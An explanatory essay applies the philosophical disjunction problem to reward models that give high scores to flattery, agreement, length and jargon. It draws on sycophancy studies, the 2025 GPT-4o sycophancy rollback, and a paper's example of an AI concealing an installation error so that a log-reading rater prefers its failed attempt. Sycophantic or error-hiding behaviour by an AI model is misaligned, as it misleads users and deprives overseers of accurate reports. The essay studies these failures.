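# The disjunction problem for reward models that also reward flattery and surface cues

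## What a reward model's high score might mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score. AI developers train reward models on records of which answers people (or other AI systems) preferred, then use the scores to train the language model that talks to users. The developers want helpful answers to score high, but answers that flatter users, agree with their beliefs or pad out a short point often do too. Praise, agreement and length are examples of cues, which are features that can raise a score without making the answer more helpful.

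Whether a high score for empty flattery is a mistake depends on what the score means. The score is mistaken if it means that the answer is helpful, but correct if it means that the answer is helpful or flattering. Researchers usually describe high scores for surface cues as a bias, which suggests that they are mistakes. A developer who agrees will try to make the model more accurate about helpfulness, while a developer who believes that the model accurately tracks a mixture of helpfulness and flattery has to change what it tracks.

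Philosophers of mind call this kind of puzzle the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984, for thoughts about animals. No published work appears to apply the problem to reward models, and neither Fodor nor the machine-learning researchers whose results bear on it have argued for extending it this way.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Training data for a reward model usually come in pairs. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one, and the dataset stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. To learn from such choices, developers mostly use a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability:

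P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). It is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, 0.69 if the two answers score the same, and 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by 2. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over many thousands of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences. The network is typically a language model with a small addition. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is a linear layer that computes the score from the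 model's hidden state (its internal activations) at the last token of the answer.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not fix their absolute level. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the differences. *Poolwise* (2026) states more generally that for any quantity c(x) that is the same for all answers to a prompt x, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) have the same loss, the same accuracy on pairs and the same ranking within each prompt. If the developers had instead fitted the scores to absolute ratings, say from 1 to 10, the loss would have penalised such a shift. With the pairwise loss, a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, and a 2.0 on one prompt and a 1.5 on another do not show that the 2.0 went to the better answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs,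 its calibration and its downstream effects, and not treating the raw score as an absolute utility. A "high" score must be one that is higher than those of other answers to the same prompt, so whatever it means must also be comparative.

The score then goes to work on a second network, the policy, which is the language model that produces the answers. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers with better-than-average scores become more likely. A penalty holds the policy close to a frozen copy of its earlier self. In symbols, the algorithm maximises the average of

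r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ frozen copy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for answers have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no further training: draw N answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. A larger N selects from further up the range of scores. Either way, helpfulness enters the process only through the score. If praise raises the score, the policy will learn to praise.

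### Smoke, measles and a fox in bad light

The content of a state is what it represents, which determines what would make the state correct or mistaken. A thought with the content "there is a dog" is correct if there is a dog and misrepresents if there is none.

Many things carry meaning but cannot misrepresent. Smoke in a forest means fire, and the rings of a stump mean the tree's age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning and distinguishes it as meaning that cannot be false: if the smoke means fire, there was a fire. A child's measles spots mean measles in this sense. The sentence "she has measles" also means that she has measles, but somebody can say it of a healthy child. Thoughts are like the sentence, since people often believe false things.

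Causal theories of content start from the idea that a mental state means "dog" because dogs cause it. But other things can cause the same state, such as a fox seen from far off in poor light. We would ordinarily say that the observer has mistaken the fox for a dog, which assumes that the state means "dog". If its causes fix its meaning, however, and they include foxes in poor light, then "dog or fox" is at least as good a candidate for that meaning. In that case the state is true of the fox, and the observer has made no error. Since anyone can construct such a disjunction for any state and any stray cause, the theory threatens to leave no room for error at all.

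Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory may imply that a few states have contents that are never false, but that it goes too far if it makes misrepresentation impossible, because misrepresentation is everywhere. Philosophers have tried to separate the causes that fix a state's content from its other causes by appealing to normal conditions, to what the state acquired the function of indicating through evolution or learning, and to asymmetric dependence among causes (Fodor's proposal). None has won general agreement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a recurring suspicion that each assumes some fact about meaning while trying to explain meaning.

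The developers of a reward model can declare that its score means helpfulness, just as people have agreed that the sign "%" means percent. Philosophers call such meaning derived. It gives people a standard by which to judge the score, but it doesn't depend on what the network learned. A developer could attach the same label to a random-number generator, and the generator's output would then "mean" helpfulness in the same derived way. The disjunction problem is about what training put into the network, so the developers' declaration doesn't resolve it.

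### Three readings

For a reward model, a helpful answer takes the place of the dog, and an unhelpful answer full of praise takes the place of the fox. Both cause a high score, which could mean at least three things.

On the helpfulness reading, a high score means that the answer is helpful, so giving a flattering answer a high score is the same kind of error as mistaking the fox for a dog. On the disjunctive reading, a high score means that the answer is helpful or has the cue, so the same score is correct. On the approval reading, which has no counterpart in the fox story, a high score means that raters would prefer the answer, whatever their reason. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this reading some support, since its left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers an answer, not that the answer is helpful. But the formula is also compatible with the helpfulness reading. *From Approximation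 to Emergence* presents the formula as assuming a latent reward, of which the raters' choices are only noisy evidence, and that reward could be taken to be the answer's helpfulness.

The word "or" needs some repair before it fits a score. "Helpful or flattering" is simply true or false of an answer, while scores come in degrees, and a reward model can rank an answer that is both helpful and flattering above one that is merely helpful. A strict "or" cannot mark that difference. Its graded counterpart is a weighted mixture. Suppose that a reward model computes

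r = quality + 0.3 × cue

and compare two answers to one prompt. The plain answer has quality 2 and no cue, so it scores 2.0. The fawning answer has quality 1 and a cue of 4, so it scores 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. The fawning answer wins by 0.2, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 55% chance of being the preferred one.

This ranking is wrong on the helpfulness reading, because 1 is less than 2, but correct on the disjunctive reading, because 2.2 is exactly the value of the mixture. On the approval reading, whether it is correct depends on the raters. Suppose they also value quality plus some weight w times the cue. They prefer the fawning answer if 1 + 4w exceeds 2, that is, if w is above 0.25. The ranking is therefore correct if w is 0.3 but wrong if w is 0.2, even though raters with the lower weight still like flattery a little.

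We should be suspicious of how easily the disjunctive reading makes the ranking correct. Someone can always describe a mixture of features that matches a network's scores, including features such as exclamation marks if necessary. On that reading, no reward model ever makes a mistake. Still, some states do have mixed contents, and a developer who deliberately trained a model to reward "accurate or at least cheerful" answers would have built one. We therefore need an argument to rule out the mixture in ordinary cases.

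### Did the raters like the flattery?

The approval reading depends on the raters, so it matters how a cue got into the training data. One way is through rater bias, where the raters themselves preferred answers because of the cue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels, unlike the labels in a mathematical dataset, are judgments made under time pressure and particular instructions. A rater may choose the longer answer because it appears more helpful, or reward a confident but wrong answer. Such raters are common enough, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators tended to prefer longer and more sycophantic answers.

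A shortcut is a cue that accompanied the preferred answers in the training data but wasn't the reason anyone preferred them. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes an example in reward models that score answers about images. The makers of one dataset, POVID, produced its rejected answers by inserting hallucinations (invented details) into standard answers. Reward models trained on it learned to associate descriptions irrelevant to the question with bad answers, and they could do so without using the image. This association came from how the bad answers were made, not from any rater's dislike of such descriptions. Length can also become a shortcut by accident. The chosen answer was the longer one in 67.8% of the pairs in another dataset, RLHF-V, but in only 31.5% of POVID's, so a model could learn from RLHF-V that long answers are good and from POVID that they are bad.

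If the cue is strong enough to have caused an unhelpful answer's high score, the three readings imply the following verdicts on that score.

| Reading | Rater bias | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | mistaken | mistaken |
| Disjunctive | correct | correct |
| Approval | correct | mistaken |

The two histories are harder to tell apart than to define, because they can leave the same trace in the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies a reward model trained on a widely used set of preference pairs from the Skywork project, and treats the model's surface cues as features that predict the chosen answer in that data. A model that uses them gets a lower loss, as one would expect whether or not the raters liked the cues.

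The next step is to vary the cue while leaving the rest of the answer alone, and to compare people's choices with reward models' scores. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature and then rewrite them back, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten by the model. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs, took the majority, and compared it with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data. Averaged over the features, the cue correlated at +0.36 with the choice of a strong reward model and at −0.12 with the human choice. The paper describes the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this understates the finding,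 because the reward model favored the cues and people leaned slightly against them.

The results behind the average differ by cue. With lists, the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, and raters choosing between an answer with a list and one without had picked the list 65.5% of the time in the training data. That looks like rater bias, or perhaps a reasonable preference for lists. Jargon looks more like a shortcut, because the training data favoured it only slightly, at 54.4%, yet the models disagreed with people on more than half of the test pairs. Sycophancy is harder to classify. The reward models favoured the flattering answer about as often as people did, but the two disagreed on a substantial share of individual pairs, so they often favoured flattery on different pairs.

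This doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. The people who judged the test pairs may not share the tastes of those who labelled the training data. The 65.5% also comes from ordinary answers, where the ones with lists may have been better in other ways too. Some cues may be impossible to sort this way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that a spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and that the information an answer carries is part of the explanation.

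### A thousand answers

Perhaps we could work out what the score means from enough statistics about it, without studying the raters. In an invented example, we take 1,000 answers, adjust their scores to be comparable across prompts, and call a score high if it is above some cut-off.

| Kind of answer | Number | High scores | Chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |
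| Flattering and unhelpful | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 600 | 30 | 0.05 |
| All | 1,000 | 380 | 0.38 |

On one natural view, a high score means whatever most reliably produces it. A helpful answer has a 0.90 chance of a high score, and an answer that is helpful or flattering has a 0.875 chance (350 in 400), so the score would mean "helpful", though the margin is narrow.

A high score might instead mean whatever it carries the most information about. Mutual information measures this as the average drop, in bits, in uncertainty about one thing after learning another. With nothing known about an answer, the uncertainty about whether its score is high is 0.958 bits. Learning whether the answer is helpful reduces that to 0.580 bits, a gain of 0.378 bits of information. Learning whether it is helpful or flattering reduces it to 0.389 bits, a gain of 0.569. By this measure, a high score means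 "helpful or flattering" rather than "helpful".

The reward model is the same in both of those paragraphs. Both thoughts belong to a family of theories that Roche and Sober examine and call purely probabilistic causal theories. On such a theory, a state's content depends only on a list of candidate contents, all of them possible causes of the state, and the probabilities that connect them to the state. Five of the theories they discuss divide as follows when applied to the 1,000 answers.

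| The score means the candidate that ... | Helpful | Helpful or flattering | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| is most probable given a high score | 0.71 | 0.92 | helpful or flattering |
| makes a high score most probable | 0.90 | 0.875 | helpful |
| gains most in probability from a high score | +0.41 | +0.52 | helpful or flattering |
| adds most to the probability of a high score | +0.52 | +0.495 | helpful |
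| correlates most strongly with a high score | 0.70 | 0.83 | helpful or flattering |

Some of these verdicts don't depend on the counts. An "or" is always at least as probable as either of its parts, so the theory in the top row favors "helpful or flattering" for any reward model that ever gives flattery a high score. The theory in the next row would never assign a mixed content, even to a model built to have one, because the chance of a high score given "helpful or flattering" is a weighted average of the chances for its two parts and can't exceed the higher of the two. This theory also has an unwelcome consequence if the model gets slightly worse. If 95 of the 100 flattering answers scored high instead of 80, flattery would produce high scores most reliably. The theory would then imply that a high score means flattery and that the model is mistaken about the 270 helpful answers.

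A more elaborate proposal uses mutual information in two steps. The first step picks the way of sorting the answers that carries the most information about the score, and the second picks the category within that sorting whose probability a high score raises by the largest factor. Sorting the answers into helpful, flattering and neither carries 0.573 bits, compared with 0.569 for the sorting that puts helpful and flattering answers in one category. Within the finer sorting, a high score multiplies the probability of "helpful" by 2.37 and that of "flattering" by 2.11, so the proposal selects "helpful". But the finer sorting can never carry less information than the coarser one, so its lead of 0.004 bits is due more to arithmetic than to anything about the model.

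Roche and Sober deliberately make their disjunction test easy. A theory passes if it selects a single content over a disjunctive one for at least one set of probabilities. Most of their basic theories pass, including the one on which a state's content is whatever makes the state most probable. They then add the distality problem. A dog causes a pattern on the retina, the pattern causes a belief, and a good theory should be able to imply that the belief is about the dog and not about the retina. The theory that passes this second test, on which the content is whatever is most probable given the state, fails the disjunction test. None of the eight basic theories passes both tests, and neither does any of the 240 hybrids formed by joining their conditions with "and" or "or".

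Reward models also have a causal chain of this kind. The answer's helpfulness affects its wording, the wording produces a hidden state at the last token, and the linear layer turns the hidden state into the score. The hidden state completely determines the score, so nothing predicts the score better. A theory on which a high score is about whatever makes it most probable therefore implies that the score is about the network's own activations rather than helpfulness or flattery.

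Roche and Sober do not rule out the approach. They give one theory that passes both tests by comparing the squares of probabilities, though they call the measure strange-looking. The theory fails once one adds the requirement that each of the two causes raises the probability of the state, as helpfulness and flattery both do in the table of 1,000 answers. A theory may also use something besides probabilities, or restrict them to special circumstances. Fred Dretske, for example, counted only what happens during a period of training, so errors are possible afterwards.

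### The same problem in other networks

Philosophers and scientists have raised the disjunction problem for neural networks in general, but not for reward models in particular. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use it against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that large AI models converge on similar internal structures because they increasingly approximate the same underlying reality. The evidence for convergence comes from measuring whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren accept that such measurements can show that two networks organise information alike, but argue that methods based on covariance cannot show why an internal state represents one thing and not another, or distinguish a correct representation from an error or a mere correlate. They recommend looking at what a state does for the system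 and at the later stages that use it.

Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they try to determine what the parts of a trained network stand for. Suppose a pattern of activation stands for horses, but a cow at night sometimes sets it off by mistake. A researcher who looks for the inputs that activate the pattern will find both horses and cows at night, and may conclude that it has a mixed meaning. The correlations would be the same if it did. Evidence about what training selected the pattern for might distinguish the two cases, since a part can have a purpose that it sometimes fails to serve, just as a heart is for pumping blood even when it stops.

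A deflationary reply to the disjunction problem is that we can tell when a system is wrong by checking what it goes on to expect, without a philosophical theory. If it treats a shape in the dark as a horse, predicts a mane and then finds horns, it was wrong. That works for an animal, and perhaps for a language model. It helps little with a reward model, because the score is the network's last step, and the network makes no further prediction about the answer that could turn out false. The policy uses the score, but its training only makes high-scoring answers more common. If those answers are flattery, nothing in that loop corrects the score.

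Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use and usability* that if representing something is just carrying information about it, there is no principled way to identify misrepresentation. They suggest that a system's task might supply the standard of error. They take a brain area that responds to faces and suppose, for the sake of argument, that it responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area represents "face or face-like object" and is never wrong. But if the animal's task is to identify others of its kind, the response to the outlet is a mistake. Baker and colleagues concede, however, that much depends on how the task is described. For a rat in a maze, the texture of the walls is irrelevant to finding the way but may be relevant to finding food, if the rat can climb out. A reward model's task can readily be described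 in two ways. If the task is to pick out helpful answers, high scores for flattery are failures. If it is to predict which answer the raters will choose, whether those scores are failures depends on what the raters were responding to when they chose.

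## Raters who preferred flattery, and the appeal to normal conditions

If raters pick flattering answers because they like flattery, a reward model that scores flattery highly has correctly learned what they prefer. The approval reading looks most plausible in this case, so it matters how common such raters are.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for raters who preferred flattery in the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a set of preference pairs from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to predict the raters' choices from those features. Its accuracy on unseen pairs was 71.3%, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single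 feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

The regression uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted mixture of features in place of the score. A mixture that includes agreement with the user therefore predicts these raters' choices about as well as a large reward model does. The two may still fail on different pairs, but we would expect similar accuracy if the reward model had learned something close to the raters' own mixture.

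Sharma and colleagues also compared convincing answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. Both people and reward models usually preferred the truthful answer, but they chose the sycophantic one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". The researchers then used the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, its 2023 assistant, to pick the best of several answers. Its picks were more truthful when the question was placed in a dialogue where the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. *Towards Understanding* (2023), a differently worded version of the same paper, concludes that such models can detect whether an answer is truthful and still prefer a less truthful one. This differs from the case of an observer who takes a distant fox for a dog because he can't tell them apart.

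More recent work makes the raters look better. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. In three human preference datasets, they graded how far each answer validated the user and separately labelled whether the user's claim was sound. The table gives the probability that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the probability that it was the less agreeable one.

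| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Raters for HH-RLHF, the source of the pairs that Sharma and colleagues analysed, leaned less towards agreement on these invalid claims than overall. Voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website where users compare models, leaned towards it much more. Community Alignment's annotators, sampled from five countries, leaned slightly the other way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what they are told to judge. They add that a dataset full of sound claims may reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model that agreement is good in general. The model would then have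 learned a shortcut even though the raters were unbiased.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then reversed the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

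This kind of shift can happen without any signal becoming less accurate. In a made-up example, a frank answer gets 2 from the primary signal and 0 from the thumbs signal, while a fawning answer gets 1 from the primary signal and 2 from the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer wins 2.0 to 1.6. At a weight of 0.6, the fawning answer wins 2.2 to 2.0, though neither signal's scores have changed.

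Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the model. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. The new model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

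The thumbs signal seems to have correctly predicted what users would like when they tried the model. OpenAI did not later discover that users had secretly disliked the model. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. So even on the approval reading, whether those high scores were mistaken may depend on when we ask the users.

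The episode is weaker evidence about what a network represents. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, listed other possible contributors, including the model's memory of past conversations, and published no test of the thumbs signal alone. It also does not say whether it trained a reward model on the thumbs data or used the data in another way.

### Sixty-four answers on each side

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* directly measures how often publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. Each prompt contains a user's wrong guess. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says he thinks it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average score.

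The researchers also used a reward model to pick the best of N new answers. On prompts where agreement had scored higher, a larger N led to more picks that repeated the user's error, while on the remaining prompts it led to fewer.

The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of the raters' preferences "rather than a failure of the reward modeling process". This comes close to the approval reading, although the paper isn't about content. The argument rests on a theorem about mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's error and the other corrects it. If p is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in a given pair, the log-odds of that choice are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, the agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds across the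 pairs are above zero.

We can't infer what most raters would choose from a higher average score for agreement, though, because the score averages log-odds instead of counting votes. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are decent and raters prefer them to the corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in about 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095, so agreement gets the lower average score.

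No raters judged the 128 answers in the experiment, and the theorem describes an ideal that no real reward model reaches. Some of the 30–40% could come from shortcuts, since an answer written to support the user may also differ from a correction in tone and confidence, and a reward model may have learned to reward those features by accident. The claim that the raters are to blame is plausible for the average reward model, but the experiment doesn't establish it for any particular prompt.

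The paper suggests two reasons why raters might favour agreement. They may like an answer that supports the user and spares him embarrassment, even if they don't share his belief. Or they may share his false belief and so think the agreeing answer is correct. The researchers conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. The +23.4% for Chatbot Arena fits this, since its voters compare answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

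The difference between these raters affects what a score means, although both leave the same record in the data. A rater who shares the misconception was trying to choose the helpful answer and failed, while one who likes to see users comforted may have chosen exactly what he wanted.

### Tree rings and good light

A tree usually adds one ring a year, but in a terrible year it may not grow enough to add one. The philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that what a sign like this means depends on what would cause it in normal conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea, twelve rings mean that a tree was twelve years old when it died because a tree takes twelve years to grow them in normal weather. If a thirteen-year-old tree is missing one ring, its rings still mean twelve years, which is the wrong age.

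The same idea gives an answer to the disjunction problem. Normal conditions for seeing include good light, a sensible distance and nothing in the way. Dogs cause the "dog" state in those conditions and foxes don't, so only dogs fix its content, and a fox that triggers it in fog causes an error. If someone confuses foxes with dogs even close up in good light, the Encyclopedia suggests that he may not have a representation of dogs, but only one of the dog family, which includes foxes.

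Fodor raised two objections to the appeal to normal conditions in 1984. First, the conditions might become part of the content. If only dogs in good light cause the state in normal conditions, why does it mean "dog" and not "dog in good light"? Second, even if the state means "dog" in good light, why should it keep that meaning in the dark? We could just as well say that it means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light, and then the state is not in error when a fox causes it in the dark. To rule this out, we need a reason why one set of conditions fixes the meaning for all the others, and the reason can't be that the state means "dog".

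Stampe did not apply his idea to reward models. The first difficulty in doing so is that it is unclear what conditions are good for scoring an answer. It is much clearer for seeing a fox, since everyone has some idea of what good light is.

### The training data as normal conditions

One possible definition is that conditions are normal when prompts and answers resemble those in the training data. Developers can apply this test without deciding what helpfulness is. They already compare performance on data like the training set with performance on unfamiliar data.

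If the raters rewarded flattery, flattering answers are among the causes of high scores under normal conditions, so flattery helps determine what a high score represents. The reward model is then like the observer who confuses foxes with dogs even in good light. Its high scores for familiar kinds of flattery are correct, but it can still be wrong about strange answers. Suppose a policy gets an enormous score by writing forty thank-yous in a row, although no answer in the training data looked like that and no rater would choose one. The thank-yous raise scores only outside normal conditions, so the score is an error.

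Treating the training distribution as normal has an awkward consequence, however, because shortcuts also operate there. If a reward model learned to favour jargon from a slight accident in the training pairs, jargon causes high scores in normal conditions just as flattery does. The model's high scores for jargon would then be correct even if no rater had ever liked jargon. This supports the disjunctive reading on familiar answers rather than the approval reading, which counts the shortcut as an error.

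Fodor's objections also apply. If the conditions become part of the content, a high score means that an answer is helpful or flattering and also resembles the training data. A high score for a brilliant answer in a style the raters never saw would then be false. If the content can instead change with the conditions, a high score might mean "helpful or flattering" on familiar answers and "helpful, flattering or full of thank-yous" on strange ones, so scoring an answer highly for its thank-yous would no longer be an error. A developer wants one standard for both kinds of answer, but that preference doesn't determine what the score means.

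### Informed and unhurried raters

We might instead call conditions normal when the raters are informed and have enough time, which is closer to Stampe's good light. If such raters would choose helpful answers over flattery, then flattery causes high scores only because the actual raters were rushed or ignorant, and those scores are mistakes. This supports the helpfulness reading.

The appeal to normal conditions needs a definition of a good rater that doesn't already depend on helpfulness. We can define good light by its brightness, without mentioning dogs. Similarly, we can define "unhurried" in minutes, and perhaps "informed" as having the relevant sources open. An experiment could then test whether such raters stop choosing flattery, and they might not. A person can know every relevant fact, take all afternoon and still like an answer that praises him. If we then say he isn't a good rater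 because praise swayed him, we have used helpfulness to choose the conditions that were supposed to explain why the score means helpfulness.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison shows how much depends on which raters are treated as normal. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation of invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. Neither group was working in conditions that impair judgment the way fog impairs vision. The voters were ordinary users, and the annotators came from a project designed to study diverse values. Calling the annotators normal because they resisted flattery assumes in advance what the score ought to track.

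An animal's eyes actually work in good light at least some of the time, but a reward model trained on hurried crowdworkers has never learned from unhurried ones. Training on unhurried raters would have been a different run and produced different weights, so it is hard to see why what those raters would have taught the model should determine what its existing weights represent.

For an already trained reward model, the closest thing to better conditions may be the request for truthful answers that Sharma and colleagues added to the dialogue. With the request, the Claude 2 reward model picked more truthful answers, although its weights hadn't changed. A high score seems to be about truth if we count the request as part of normal conditions, and about a mixture if we count its absence as normal. This looks like an example, in an actual network, of Fodor's objection about changing conditions.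 But the score could also have meant "helpful" or "raters would prefer this" both times, since a truthful answer is the most helpful one for a user who asks for the truth, and a rater would probably judge accordingly. We can't tell from the experiment alone which description is right.

### What the reward model was kept for

Ruth Millikan uses "normal conditions" differently from Stampe, and she capitalizes "Normal" to mark the difference. Her Normal conditions are those that explain how a mechanism did in the past what it was selected to do. They don't have to be common. Most acorns rot or get eaten, but the soil and water in which a few became oaks are Normal conditions for acorns. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes the ingredients of this kind of theory as a selected mechanism with the right downstream use.

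Training somewhat resembles selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares how a language model's weights change under pressure to reduce the loss with how traits evolve, and suggests that the finished weights encode the functions training selected them for. If we extend this to a reward model, we have to ask what function training selected its flattery-detecting weights for.

Consider pairs in which 60% of raters choose the flattering answer over a more helpful one. A reward model that predicts 60% has an average loss of 0.67 on these pairs. One that ignores flattery and gives the flattering answer a 30% chance has an average loss of 0.87. Training pushes the weights towards the first model because it better predicts what the raters chose. Whether flattery helps users plays no part in this explanation. The Normal conditions for these weights are therefore those in which raters like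 flattery, and the approval reading is the natural one.

Unlike the training distribution, Millikan's Normal conditions can also, in principle, distinguish shortcuts from rater bias. If the raters liked the cue itself, the weights worked by tracking something that influenced the raters. If the cue merely accompanied better answers, the weights worked because of that correlation, so the Normal explanation has to mention it. When the cue then earns a high score without a better answer, the conditions are not Normal.

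The answer changes if we ask which reward model the company kept. A developer may train several, use each to train a policy, and keep the one whose policy helps users most. That model's selected function might then be to produce helpful policies, and scores that led to flattery would be failures to perform it. But companies also keep what users like. OpenAI released the April update partly because trial users had liked it, then withdrew it after seeing how it behaved. Whether user approval was the basis for selection depends on whether we count the release or the withdrawal. Millikan's conditions make content depend on a history of selection, and a reward model's history includes more than one kind.

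### Could a model of the raters' beliefs set the standard?

One objection to appealing to good raters was that we seem to need the concept of helpfulness to say which raters are good. Research on raters who see only part of what an AI did offers a possible reply. We could find out what the actual raters believed and correct for it, instead of looking for perfectly informed raters.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI that installs software while a rater reads only the log. The AI installs a graphics driver, which is worth +1 to the rater, and then fails to install a second package, which is worth −5. If the log shows the error, the rater values the attempt at −4. If the AI hides the error message, the rater sees only the driver and values the same attempt at +1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this 5-point difference gives the hidden failure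 a 99% chance of being preferred over the visible one.

The paper replaces the true value of what happened, G, with the value that the rater expects given what he sees:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β × [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

Here o and o′ are what the rater observes in the two cases, B contains his beliefs about what really happened given each observation, and β is how sharply his choices follow his values. Lang and colleagues show that if each course of events always produces the same observation, standard training with unlimited comparisons yields a reward model that measures how good events look to the rater, not how good they are. They also prove that a policy that is best by that measure but not by the true one has at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal policy. One is that it looks better but raters overestimate it more. The other is that raters underestimate it less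 but its true value is lower, for instance because it fills the log with details that nobody wanted.

This is an ideal case for the approval reading. The learned score exactly matches what the rater would prefer given the evidence he has, and it rewards hiding errors.

If we know B, we can infer what the rater values from his choices, but sometimes only partly. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI has suppressed error messages. We can learn from his choices only the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. If he thinks them equally likely, values of 4 and 4 lead to the same choices as values of 10 and −2. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and show that in some cases it disappears. They tested the correction in four small simulations. Standard training never found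 the best policy, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

People don't hold beliefs about every detail of what an AI did, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use beliefs about a limited number of features. They cite a simulated robot hand that raters rewarded for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knows that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball can attribute their approval to grasping.

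A similar correction is possible for flattery, although neither paper applies its method to that case. Suppose a rater gives weight a to an answer's accuracy and weight w to its agreement with the user. The user has made a false claim. One answer agrees with the claim and the other corrects it.

| | Rater shares the user's false belief | Rater knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent value of the agreeing answer | a + w | w |
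| Apparent value of the correcting answer | 0 | a |
| Lead of the agreeing answer | a + w | w − a |

If raters who share the belief choose the agreeing answer 88% of the time, its lead is 2, so a + w = 2. These raters could care only about accuracy and have been fooled (a = 2, w = 0), or they could care only about agreement (a = 0, w = 2). If raters with the same values who know the truth choose the agreeing answer 27% of the time, its lead is −1, so w − a = −1. Together, the two equations give a = 1.5 and w = 0.5, which means the raters mostly wanted accuracy but had a mild preference for agreement.

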